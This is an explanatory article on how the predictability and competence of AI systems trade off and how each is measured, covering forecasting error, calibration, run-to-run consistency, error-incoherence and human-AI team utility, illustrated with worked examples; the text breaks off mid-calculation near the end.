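# Trade-offs between the predictability and the competence of AI systems, and how to measure them

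## What it means for an AI system to be predictable, and to be competent

The predictability of an AI system is the degree to which someone can say in advance what the system will do, or whether it will succeed. Its competence is how well it does its task. Engineers have mostly pursued competence and reported it as one figure, such as the share of test questions that a system answers correctly. People who work with the system, or are responsible for what it does, also need to know when to rely on it and when to step in, which they can't learn from that figure. For at least two decades, automation researchers have worried that a system can become more competent only by becoming less predictable. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how one defines the two terms.

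### Where the demand for predictability comes from

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), by Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, is an early and explicit statement of the demand for predictability. It starts from teams of people and gives four requirements for joint activity. Participants must agree to work together, be able to predict one another's actions, be able to redirect one another, and maintain shared knowledge. Prediction matters because when one person's next step depends on another's, neither can plan without a fair idea of what the other will do. Skilled teams get that idea from long practice together, and organisations with high staff turnover get it from written procedures. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others not to expect normal driving.

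The third of the ten challenges extends the requirement to machines, so that people and automated agents on a team must be able to predict each other. The cases that Klein and colleagues had in mind came largely from aviation. Flight management systems often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation can also compensate for ice on a wing without any sign until it nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew then takes over late and unprepared. These are observations from practice, and Klein and colleagues report no experiment that compared a predictable cockpit with an unpredictable one. They do note that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable, a difficulty that concerns later researchers. They add that predictability takes time and energy in any case, because team members must send signals and watch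 their partners.

The icing case shows why writers on human control care so much about prediction. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross on control over weapons, lists what a supervisor needs to intervene: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism for taking over. Someone who cannot see a failure coming lacks sufficient awareness and time. For the same reason, *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) calls predictability a prerequisite for effective control. It found that people were worse at predicting an AI pilot's landings in a video game than a human pilot's.

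Supervisors also need predictability to decide beforehand which jobs to hand over. A self-driving car that cannot cope with every road is still useful if its owner knows which roads it can cope with. Predictability also matters for responsibility, because liability for damage often depends on whether somebody could have foreseen the risk, and is hard to assign when nobody could. The ICRC has this concern about autonomous weapons, since the person who launches one does not know the specific target, or exactly when and where it will strike.

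### Predictable to whom, about what, and how far ahead

Whether a system is predictable depends on who is predicting it and what they know. Stefik (2024), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, gives the example of football players, who want their teammates, but not their opponents, to know what they will do next. Teammates can predict the same play that surprises opponents because only they know the team's code.

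*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes a research field of that name, compares six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. All six have the same average success, 62.5%, over journeys that vary in how winding the road is and how thick the fog is, but their failures are distributed differently. Car A's success depends on the bends and car B's on the fog, so a simple rule using one measurement predicts either of them well. For C and D, the rule needs both measurements. For E and F, no simple rule based on bends and fog works. A ranking by average success would put cars A and E level, but a passenger in car A can tell from the map when to take the wheel, while a passenger in car E knows little beyond the 62.5% average.

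Cars C and D are hard to predict until the forecaster measures a second thing, which makes them easy to predict without changing the cars themselves. The paper therefore defines unpredictability relative to the forecaster's resources, as the error that remains after the best forecast possible with those resources. More data or computing can reduce that error. In a deterministic system they could in principle eliminate it, but real chance, as with a biased coin, leaves some error that no forecaster can remove. Cars E and F may involve real chance, or it may be that nobody has understood them yet.

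The forecaster can be a person, the system itself, or another model. A person relies on a mental model, a belief about what the system does and when it errs. The most useful part of it is the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. A system forecasts its own success when it states how confident it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictability" only for whether an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its performance. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which a self-driving car that displays no confidence level may still be quite predictable to an owner who has noticed that it has trouble in fog.

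*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a small, separate model that learned to forecast how well four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would do on data-formatting tasks. Refusing every task for which the small model predicted less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The GPT-3 versions' own confidence was a slightly better guide, but getting it requires running GPT-3 first.

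What is being predicted matters just as much. Outcome predictability is how well a given predictor can say in advance whether the system will succeed on a given task. Action predictability is how well the predictor can say what the system will do, step by step. The ICRC draws much the same distinction between knowing the outcome and knowing the process. Someone who asks a language model for a sales speech wants low action predictability, because they hope for wording that nobody would have guessed, but they still want to be sure that the speech will follow the outline and offend no one.

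Forecasts also differ in how far ahead they look and how far they depart from familiar circumstances. A user wants to know whether the next answer will be right, while a company planning a new model wants to know how it will score after months of training. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who has watched an agent in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in a changed one. The observations may fit several accounts of how the agent sees the world, and these can imply different choices. The paper therefore defines two degrees of predictability. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

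How predictable a system feels to people can differ from how well they can predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed 200 people 20 verdicts, half of them wrong, from a simple program that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative, then asked them to guess its verdicts on new sentences. Explanations of the verdicts changed how predictable the program felt but did not improve people's guesses. Adding random noise to the program made the guesses worse without making the program feel less predictable, though each noisy version had only 25 participants, too few to rule out a modest drop in that feeling. The result is still reason enough not to use a questionnaire about predictability to measure how well people can predict a system.

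### Consistency, reliability and explainability

Consistency is how similar a system's results or actions are when it repeats the same task. A spam filter that classifies the same email the same way every time is perfectly consistent, but its owner may have no idea which of tomorrow's emails it will wrongly block. Inconsistency does limit prediction, just as someone who knows everything about a die still can't predict the next throw. Schuff and colleagues distinguish unpredictability that comes from having seen too little, which more observation removes, from unpredictability that comes from randomness, which more observation does not remove.

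The ICRC uses "reliability" for how often a system fails and "predictability" for how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A car that fails whenever there is fog is unreliable in a foggy country, but its failures there are easy to predict. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary built on the concerns of an expert panel, also separates the two terms because failure can be predictable. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless, so predictability alone is not a sensible goal. Usage varies across the literature. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability in their narrow sense, and safety, by which they mean a limit on how bad the failures get.

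Explainability concerns the reasons for a system's behavior. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations disarmament research institute, distinguishes a predictable system, which does what people expect, from an understandable one, which does it for intelligible reasons. A program that labels every mole harmless can be explained completely in one line, and its action predictability is perfect because everyone knows its next output. But its outcome predictability is poor, because a doctor could only find out which verdicts are wrong by examining the moles, which is the job the program was supposed to do. The opposite case is also common. As Kandul and colleagues note, people can forecast a system's performance from its past accuracy without understanding how it works.

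### Competence alone and team performance

Competence, in the strict sense, is how well a system does a task by itself, measured by its accuracy, success rate or score. Team performance is how well a person and the system do the task together, counting errors, time and effort. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with tennis in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, noting that the top-ranked singles player may not be the best doubles partner.

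Their model of teamwork shows how the two can differ. A system recommends a decision, and the person either accepts it or works the case out alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *β* points, and working the case out subtracts *λ* points for effort. If the person is right with probability *a* when working alone, they should accept whenever the system's confidence is at least *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*). For a person who never errs, with *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, the threshold is 75%.

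Suppose two systems each handle 100 cases with those payoffs. One is right on 70 cases but reports 70% confidence on all of them, so the person can't tell which answers are right. Accepting everything would earn 40 points, so the person redoes every case and the team earns 50. The other system is right on only 60 cases, but the person can tell which 60. Accepting those and redoing the rest earns 60 + 20 = 80 points, 30 more than with the more accurate system. The model relies on strong assumptions, above all that the person knows how far to trust each recommendation and acts on that knowledge, and people often do neither.

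Experiments with people confirm that a team's performance can change even when the AI's competence does not. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) left the AI unchanged and told some participants how it tends to behave and err. The effect varied by task. In one task, the AI improved participants' performance significantly only when it came with the descriptions, partly because people overrode its systematic mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with more than 1,500 participants, explanations raised the team's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, which left hardly any net benefit over showing the system's confidence. Labeling a teammate as an AI can also affect performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposed AI did worse than all-human teams,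 even though a human expert secretly controlled it.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say there is a trade-off between predictability and competence may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

One claim is that making a system more predictable lowers its performance. A navigation app that always keeps to the main road lets a family know which way the driver will come, but the driver will sometimes sit in traffic that a less restricted app would have avoided. Testing the claim requires making a single system more predictable, by a rule or by training, and checking whether its score falls. An unchanged or higher score counts against the claim. Comparing two off-the-shelf products is weak evidence because they differ in too many other ways. The claim also cannot be a general law about outcomes because, as *Predictable Artificial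 Intelligence* points out, a system that always succeeds is as predictable as one that always fails.

Another claim is that capability reduces predictability. A thermostat that learns a household's habits may heat the house better than an old one that switches on at 19 degrees, but make it harder to predict when the heating will start. Testing the claim requires systems of differing competence, with the same tasks and the same forecaster. If forecasts get worse as competence rises, the claim gains support, and if they hold steady or improve, it loses support. However, a system that seldom fails is easy to forecast by predicting success every time, so forecasts can improve just because failures become rarer. In the GPT-3 experiment, the success rate rose from 52% for the smallest version to 69% for the largest, and the outside program's forecasting error (the average squared gap between forecast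 and result) fell from 0.144 to 0.125. The error of a forecaster who knew only each version's average success rate would have fallen by nearly the same proportion, from about 0.25 to 0.21, which indicates that the failures had become rarer but no easier to pick out.

Bansal and colleagues argue that a weaker but more predictable system can make a better partner, though their own results are mixed. Suppose an old dictation program garbles names and little else, while its successor makes fewer mistakes but makes them anywhere. A typist only has to check the names in the old program's output, but has to reread every line of the new one's. The claim is supported if a team does better with the weaker system once time and effort are counted, and it fails if team results simply follow the system's solo accuracy. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff, using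 a simulated user in place of people. The expected payoff usually rose, often while accuracy fell. But the total points from actual right and wrong decisions fell on all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and hospital deaths.

These claims can be true or false independently. For example, more capable systems might be harder to predict because people give them harder and more varied work, yet making any one of them more predictable might not reduce its competence. An organisation would then have no reason to settle for a weaker system, even if it is currently the better partner, because it could make the stronger one more predictable instead.

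## How predictability and competence are measured

Two researchers with the same test results can disagree about which of two systems is more predictable because they use different measures. Some measures require a record of past successes and failures, some require running the same task many times, and some require people to predict what a system will do. Several measures also change with competence, even if the remaining failures are as hard to anticipate as before.

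### Forecasting error

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also gives its definition of unpredictability as a formula. The formula starts with a family of forecasting methods that somebody could afford to use, such as every formula that relies on a single measurement of the task. Each method gives a probability of success for every task and pays a penalty that depends on what then happens. The system's unpredictability is the lowest average penalty that any method in the family can reach:

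unpredictability = min over *f* in *F* of E[*S*(*f*(task), outcome)]

*F* is the family of methods, *S* is the penalty and E is the average over tasks. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. The average of this penalty is the Brier score. A forecast of 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The Brier score is called a "proper" scoring rule because forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe.

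To use this definition, a researcher needs a set of tasks with descriptions and recorded outcomes, plus further tasks that were not used to build the forecasts. In practice nobody can try every method in a family, so the published figure is the error of the best forecaster built so far.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists five ways of forecasting whether an agent will complete a task in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents search simulated arenas for a reward. Accuracy, measured by Brier score (lower is better), varies widely with the forecaster. Predicting the more common outcome with full certainty scores 0.453. Predicting the average success rate of all agents scores 0.248, and predicting each agent's own average scores 0.176. A program that also has all the recorded features of the task scores 0.148, and one with only the reward's size, distance and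 position scores 0.154. Knowing how good each agent was in general therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement from 0.248 to 0.148.

In the same competition, an agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests that someone who weighs both properties might prefer Juohmaru. Two agents from one contest can't establish how often a more accurate agent is less predictable.

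### Choosing which tasks to hand over

An operator who wants to use a system only where it is dependable has to identify the tasks that qualify. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls these tasks the validity envelope and defines it as the largest part of the expected tasks for which average success is at least *ω* and the forecasting error is at most *σ*. The operator chooses both limits. A delivery company might accept *ω* = 0.95 for parcels but want a far stricter limit for medicines, and the same vehicle would then have two envelopes of different sizes. The envelope is also valid only for the mix of tasks on which it was measured.

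The accuracy-rejection curve shows how a system's accuracy changes as its operator refuses more tasks. A forecaster ranks the tasks by how likely the system is to succeed at them. The operator refuses the bottom 10%, then the bottom 20%, and so on, and plots the system's accuracy on the tasks that remain. The curve rises if the forecaster can tell which tasks the system is more likely to get right, and stays flat at the system's average accuracy if it can't.

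*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for language models, summarizes performance by the area under this curve. It also reports a "predictably valid region", the share of tasks the operator can keep while accuracy on them stays above a chosen level. Each score is for a language model paired with an "assessor", a separate program that forecasts the model's errors. In one of the paper's illustrations, a less accurate model ranks above a more accurate one because its failures are easier to predict. A weakness of the area is that it averages over every rejection rate, including those at which the operator would refuse nearly all the work.

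The earlier experiment with GPT-3 on data-formatting tasks is an old but clear example of rejection in practice. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) used as its assessor a random forest, a program that combined the results of 100 decision trees. Its inputs were simple facts about the text, such as whether it contained digits, and about the language model, such as its size. They did not include the model's answer.

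Refusing every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 5,114 of 11,118 failures and gave up 226 of 13,707 correct answers. The success rate on the remaining tasks was 69%, up from 55% without the rule, so nearly a third of the answers users received were still wrong. A higher threshold would have avoided more failures but given up more correct answers. Running the assessor took a tiny fraction of the computing needed to run GPT-3. The experiment covered one narrow kind of work, with features chosen for it, so it is weak evidence of how well an assessor would do with open-ended requests.

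### Consistency from run to run

Forecasting error needs only one attempt at each task. To measure consistency, a researcher has to run the same task repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues ran each one five times. For each task they took the share of successful runs, *p̂*, and calculated

outcome consistency = (2*p̂* − 1)²

before averaging over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

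Five runs can never split evenly, so the lowest possible score is 0.04, for a split of three to two. A split of four to one scores 0.36. If a task has a 50% chance of success on each run, its true consistency is 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2 because luck sometimes produces four or five results of the same kind. In general, *K* runs of a task with true consistency *c* have an expected score of *c* + (1 − *c*)/*K*. Rabanser and colleagues note that they use the "biased" form of the variance, which inflates scores in this way. This does little harm when every system gets five runs, but comparing those scores with someone else's 20-run results would be misleading. Multiplying a five-run score by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 corrects for this. Readers also found a mistake in how an earlier preprint of the paper calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that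 version may not match the published ones.

Two agents can both succeed every time and still take different steps. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure trajectory consistency, which is how similar an agent's steps are across runs, in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. The other compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. In both cases the score is 1 minus the average difference.

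Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, and on the next run it starts with the tests, then reads and edits. The mix of actions is identical, so the agent scores 1 for consistency in its mix of actions. Turning one order into the other takes two changes in a sequence of three, so it scores only 0.33 for consistency in order. A reviewer would notice the difference. However, an agent that takes the same wrong steps in the same order every time scores 1 on both measures, and neither measures whether anyone could have predicted those steps. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out when variety is welcome, as in brainstorming.

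Resource consistency measures how much a system's use of resources, such as money, time or calls to other programs, varies between runs. For each resource, the researcher divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The score is e raised to minus the average of these ratios, so it is 1 if resource use never varies. The score can stay well above 0 even when resource use varies widely. Rabanser and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on the next. Those two runs would still score about 0.4, using the population form of the standard deviation.

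All these scores depend on the test settings. Where they could, Rabanser and colleagues used a "temperature" of zero. This setting controls how randomly a language model picks its words. They point out that people often use higher temperatures to get better answers, so the tests may overstate how consistent an agent would be in practice.

### Stated confidence

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. The usual method sorts tasks into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more tasks:

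calibration error = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |success rate in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of tasks in a bin and *N* is the total. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a team that blocks a software change whenever a reviewing agent reports more than 85% confidence that it has found a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the team will block many sound changes. But a system can easily be well calibrated even if its stated confidence isn't useful. The system in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated because it stated 70% confidence on all 100 cases and was right on 70 of them.

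Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is measured by pairing every success with every failure and finding the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A tie usually counts as half, so an agent with the same confidence on every task scores 0.5, the same as guessing. An agent scores 1 if every success had higher confidence than every failure. Since only the order matters, an agent can score 1 even if its stated percentages are far too high.

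The measure needs a reasonable number of both successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, one of which, τ-bench, simulates an airline help desk and has 26 tasks in its corrected form. An agent that succeeds on 90% of them fails only two or three per pass, so a single odd case can change the result a lot.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that both properties are necessary when a confidence threshold decides whether a system should act, abstain or ask for help. The Brier score combines them as the sum of a calibration loss, which comes from misstated probabilities, and a refinement loss, which comes from failing to separate successes from failures. In the GPT-3 experiment, the outside assessor had a Brier score of 0.135 (0.024 for calibration and 0.111 for refinement). The models' own confidence did better, at 0.110 (0.005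 and 0.105). The assessor was almost as good at separating successes from failures, and most of the difference came from its less accurate probabilities, which Zhou and colleagues thought a standard adjustment could improve.

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's overall predictability as 1 minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. They ask for the confidence after the agent has finished the task, which helps a user decide whether to accept the result but is too late to help them decide whether to assign the task. Pan and colleagues are concerned that a correct answer can follow from an invalid argument, so they would score confidence against the soundness of the process as well as the final answer.

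### Error-incoherence

When a system fails, it may make the same mistake each time or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the balance between the two with a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

In its simplest form, bias² is the squared distance between the system's average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every mistake repeats exactly and 1 if the answers to each question vary but average out to the right one.

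Statisticians usually apply this decomposition to many models trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues apply it to a single model that answers the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. For coding tasks, they record which tests each program passes and compare the results with a perfect record. For multiple-choice questions, their main version replaces squared distances with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, but they report similar patterns with squared distances. They also change the worked examples in the prompt between runs on these questions, so the variance includes the model's sensitivity to the prompt. A user who always writes the same prompt might see less variance.

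Bias is defined relative to a correct answer. The open-ended questions about safety had no single correct answer, so Hägele and colleagues could report only how much the answers to them varied.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.25. If its successor has 0.05 of each, error-incoherence doubles to 0.50, although the variance has halved and the total error has fallen from 0.40 to 0.10. Hägele and colleagues also note that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence. The ratio is useful for describing what kind of failures remain, but the variance itself is needed to tell how much a model's answers will vary.

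### Paying people to predict

People usually decide whether to rely on a system, but none of the measures so far involves them. The direct way to test whether people can predict an AI is to show participants a task, ask whether the AI will get it right, and pay them for correct predictions so that they answer carefully.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and another player, either a person or a language model, had got right. They received $7 plus up to $2 for accurate estimates of the other player's score, and two thirds of them learned the true scores after each set. Estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, so a study's result may depend on how long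 its participants have had to learn.

Estimating how many answers are correct is easier than knowing which ones are wrong. A participant who expects 9 correct answers out of 12 may be right without knowing which three are wrong. An accurate total is enough for choosing between two assistants, but not for deciding which answers to check.

If a system is right 80% of the time, a participant asked to predict whether each answer will be right can score 80% by always saying "right", without looking at the questions. A group that scores 75% has done worse than that. Researchers should therefore report how far people beat the strategy of always guessing the more common outcome. They can also choose the questions so that the system gets half of them wrong, which lowers the baseline to 50%, but participants then see far more failures than they would in ordinary use.

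Paying participants a fixed sum per correct guess makes the problem worse. Someone who thinks the system has a 60% chance of answering one question correctly and a 95% chance on another will earn the most on average by guessing "right" both times, so the researcher can't see the difference in confidence. Asking for probabilities and paying according to the Brier score would reveal it, though the rule is harder to explain to participants.

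### How competence affects the scores

Imagine a system that succeeds on every task with the same probability *p*, entirely by chance. The best possible forecast is *p* each time. A success then costs (1 − *p*)² and a failure costs *p*², so the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This comes to 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.09 when it is 90%. The score improves by almost two thirds, even though in both cases nobody can distinguish failures from successes in advance. On the scale that Rabanser and colleagues use, predictability would rise from 0.75 to 0.91.

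The same thing happens at the bottom of the range. The smallest language model in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues got only 1.8% of its tasks right, and the assessor's Brier score for it was 0.005. The largest Google model they tested got 57% right, and the assessor's Brier score for it was 0.164. By this measure the smallest model was more than 30 times as predictable, but Zhou and colleagues warn readers to treat such figures with caution.

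*PredictaBoard* makes the general point that Brier scores are not comparable between models with different success rates, and discusses a correction developed by the statistician Robert Winkler. A simpler and widely used correction compares the forecaster with one who knows only the average success rate, *q*:

skill = 1 − Brier score / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

A forecaster with no knowledge of individual tasks has a skill of 0, and a perfect one has a skill of 1. The GPT-3 assessor has a skill of 0.42 for both the smallest and the largest version. The correction becomes unstable when failures are rare. At a success rate of 99%, 1,000 tasks contain about ten failures, and the result depends on how well the forecaster predicted those ten.

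Outcome consistency is open to the same objection. For the chance-driven system it equals (2*p* − 1)², which is 0 when *p* is 50% and 0.64 when it is 90%. No system with an average accuracy of 90% can have a true consistency below 0.64, while one with an average of 50% can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. However, an accuracy of 90% is already enough to rule out low consistency scores.

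Error-incoherence moves the other way. If a success counts as 1, a failure as 0 and the target is 1, the chance-driven system has a bias² of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, so error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by this total, equals the success rate *p*. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% raises error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.9. For the same change, a researcher using error-incoherence would report that the system had become less coherent in its failures, while one using the Brier score or outcome consistency would report that it had become more predictable.

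Discrimination does not have this problem, because it stays at 0.5 for the chance-driven system whatever the system's success rate. However, it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If a test mixes primary-school sums with open research problems, almost any confidence score will look informative, because it only has to separate the two kinds of question.

### Two systems on the same ten tasks

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. System X has a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks, fails at random, and always states 90% confidence. System Y always succeeds on six of the tasks, where it states 70% confidence, and always fails on the other four, where it states 50%. The table gives expected values. For the two rows on usable tasks, the operator knows each system's success rate on each task.

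| Measure | System X | System Y | More predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of a forecaster who knows only the average success rate | 0.09 | 0.24 | X |
| Brier score of a forecaster who knows the success rate on each task | 0.09 | 0 | Y |
| Share of tasks usable if accuracy must be at least 85% | 100% | 70% | X |
| Share of tasks usable if accuracy must be at least 95% | 0% | 60% | Y |
| Outcome consistency over five runs | 0.71 | 1 | Y |
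| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0 | 0.38 | X |
| Discrimination of stated confidence | 0.5 | 1 | Y |
| Brier score of stated confidence | 0.09 | 0.15 | X |
| Error-incoherence (lower means more repeatable errors) | 0.9 | 0 | Y |

A person who is new to both systems can predict X more accurately than Y, because always guessing "it will succeed" is right 90% of the time for X and 60% for Y. After a few rounds, the same person can list the four tasks that Y fails on and predict its results without error, but practice can't raise anyone's accuracy on X above 90%.

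Y's poor calibration can be corrected because its confidence already separates its successes from its failures perfectly. Reading 70% as certain success and 50% as certain failure would lower the Brier score of its stated confidence from 0.15 to 0. No similar correction is available for X, because its confidence is already as accurate as it can be, even though it doesn't identify any of X's failures.

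### Measures of competence

A simple way to measure competence is to run each task once and count the successes. By this measure, X beats Y by 90% to 60%. Pan and colleagues call average task success the least informative form of evidence because it hides the steps taken, the amount of use, whether failures occur together, and how serious they are. Errors in the test can also make the average wrong. Of the 50 airline tasks originally in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as incorrect answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues dropped them. This raised accuracy and also improved measured calibration, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key marks it wrong.

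With several runs per task, a researcher can report either the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeds, known as pass@*k*, or the share on which all *k* runs succeed, known as pass^*k*. If a task has a success probability *p* and the runs are independent, these are

at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
success every time = *p*^*k*

averaged over tasks. With five runs, X has at least one success on practically every task but succeeds every time on only 59% of them. Y scores 60% on both. The system that was 30 points ahead in a single run is slightly behind once every run has to succeed.

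The calculation has to be done task by task. Raising Y's average of 60% to the fifth power would give 8%, which is far too low because Y succeeds on the same six tasks every time. The formulas also fail if runs are not independent, for example when a server fault spoils several at once. In that case, it is safer to count the actual outcomes.

The right measure depends on how the output will be used. Counting at least one success in several attempts is fair when answers are easy to check, as with a program that must pass a set of tests, because the user can discard the failures. It overstates competence when nobody can recognise the good answer. On questions with four options, random guessing will produce at least one right answer in five attempts 76% of the time. Requiring success on every attempt suits a help desk that must give each customer the same refund. Pan and colleagues would also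 require each run to leave stored data in the correct state and cause no side effects. Requiring success every time becomes very strict as *k* grows: a system that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. This measure also mixes competence with consistency, so it is poorly suited to testing for a trade-off between them.

Researchers use the compatibility score to check whether an update has broken something that used to work, which the figures above don't measure. The score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

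Team utility counts what a person and a system earn together, for example under the points system of Bansal and colleagues described earlier, with its penalty *β* for a wrong decision and its cost *λ* for effort. If the system is right on a task with probability *c* and the person with probability *a*, the expected points are

accepting the system's answer: *c* − *β*(1 − *c*)
working it out alone: *a* − *β*(1 − *a*) − *λ*

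With *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, a person who never errs alone should accept everything from X and expect 8 points from the ten tasks. With Y, if they know which six tasks it can do, they should accept those and do the other four themselves, which also earns 8. Which system is better depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong decision loses 2 points, the team with X expects 7 and the team with Y still earns 8. If it loses only half a point, the team with X expects 8.5 and the team with Y again earns 8. Studies of team performance therefore have to report the penalties used for errors and effort, since different penalties could reverse the result.

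Team utility also depends on what the person knows. Y's stated confidence never exceeds 70%. With *β* = 1 again, that is below the 75% threshold calculated earlier, so a newcomer who takes the stated confidence at face value redoes all ten tasks and earns 5 points.

Complementarity is a stricter standard, which Kelly and colleagues define as a team doing better than either the person or the AI alone. With *β* = 1, the person alone earns 5 points. X alone is expected to earn 8, and adding a person gains nothing. Y alone would earn 2, and an experienced user raises that to 8. Both teams score 8, but only the team with Y achieves complementarity.

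## Formal arguments about whether one must cost the other

Systems X and Y are hypothetical, so they prove only that a trade-off is possible. Several writers have argued that a trade-off is unavoidable, or at least that many tasks are structured in a way that produces one. Their arguments are mostly valid, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### Restricting what a system may do

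Suppose a system can choose from a set of plans, and a rule removes some of them to make the system easier to predict. The best remaining plan can't beat the best plan in the original set, because the original set contains both:

best solo score under the rule ≤ best solo score without it

This holds for any task and any way of scoring it, but the two sides can be equal. If a robot can load a dishwasher in a thousand equally good orders, it loses nothing by using the same order every time.

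By the inequality, a restriction can't improve the best achievable score, but it can improve the score a system actually gets, because real systems often fall short of their best. A chess program with one second to think may find a better move among five sensible candidates than among all forty legal ones. A simple statistical model often does better on new data than a complicated one that has memorised its training examples.

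A similar argument shows that a system working alone doesn't need to be inconsistent to score as well as possible. If it picks at random between several plans, its expected score is a weighted average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best plan's score. It could therefore do at least as well by always following the best plan. This assumes that the system can remember what it has seen and that nobody else is adjusting their behavior in response to it.

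A partner does adjust to a system's behavior, so restricting the system can make the team faster. For example, a warehouse robot might bring parts to a worker through one of two aisles. Each day one aisle is clear and takes 2 minutes, while the other is crowded and takes 4. Left and right are clear equally often, and only the robot knows which is clear. A robot that can choose its aisle always takes 2 minutes, and one that must use the left aisle takes 3 on average. But the worker has to meet the robot where it comes out, and going to the wrong exit adds 4 minutes. If the robot can choose, the worker guesses wrong half the time, so the team needs 2 + 2 = 4 minutes on average. If the robot must use the left aisle, the worker always knows where to go, so the team needs only 3 minutes on average, even though the robot is a minute slower.

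The rule helps only if the worker knows about it. If the robot used the left aisle every day without the worker realising, it would be slow and the worker would still have to guess. The gain also depends on how much time a wrong guess wastes. If going to the wrong exit wasted less than 2 minutes, the team would do better with the free robot.

A message may also inform the worker with less delay than the rule does. If the free robot sent one naming its aisle, and reading it took less than a minute, the team would beat the 3 minutes it needs under the rule. In general, a partner who knows the system's plan in advance doesn't need the system to be restricted, because the two can choose the best joint plan from the full set. The case for restricting a system is therefore strongest where communication is slow, unreliable or distracting.

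### What known errors are worth

The value of knowing a system's errors can be large. In an experiment that the next section describes, participants earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer from an AI, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for overriding it. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and its user knows exactly when. The user accepts the right answers, overrides the rest, and earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round. Another system is right 90% of the time but errs at random. Its user does best to accept everything, which earns

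0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.0 cents

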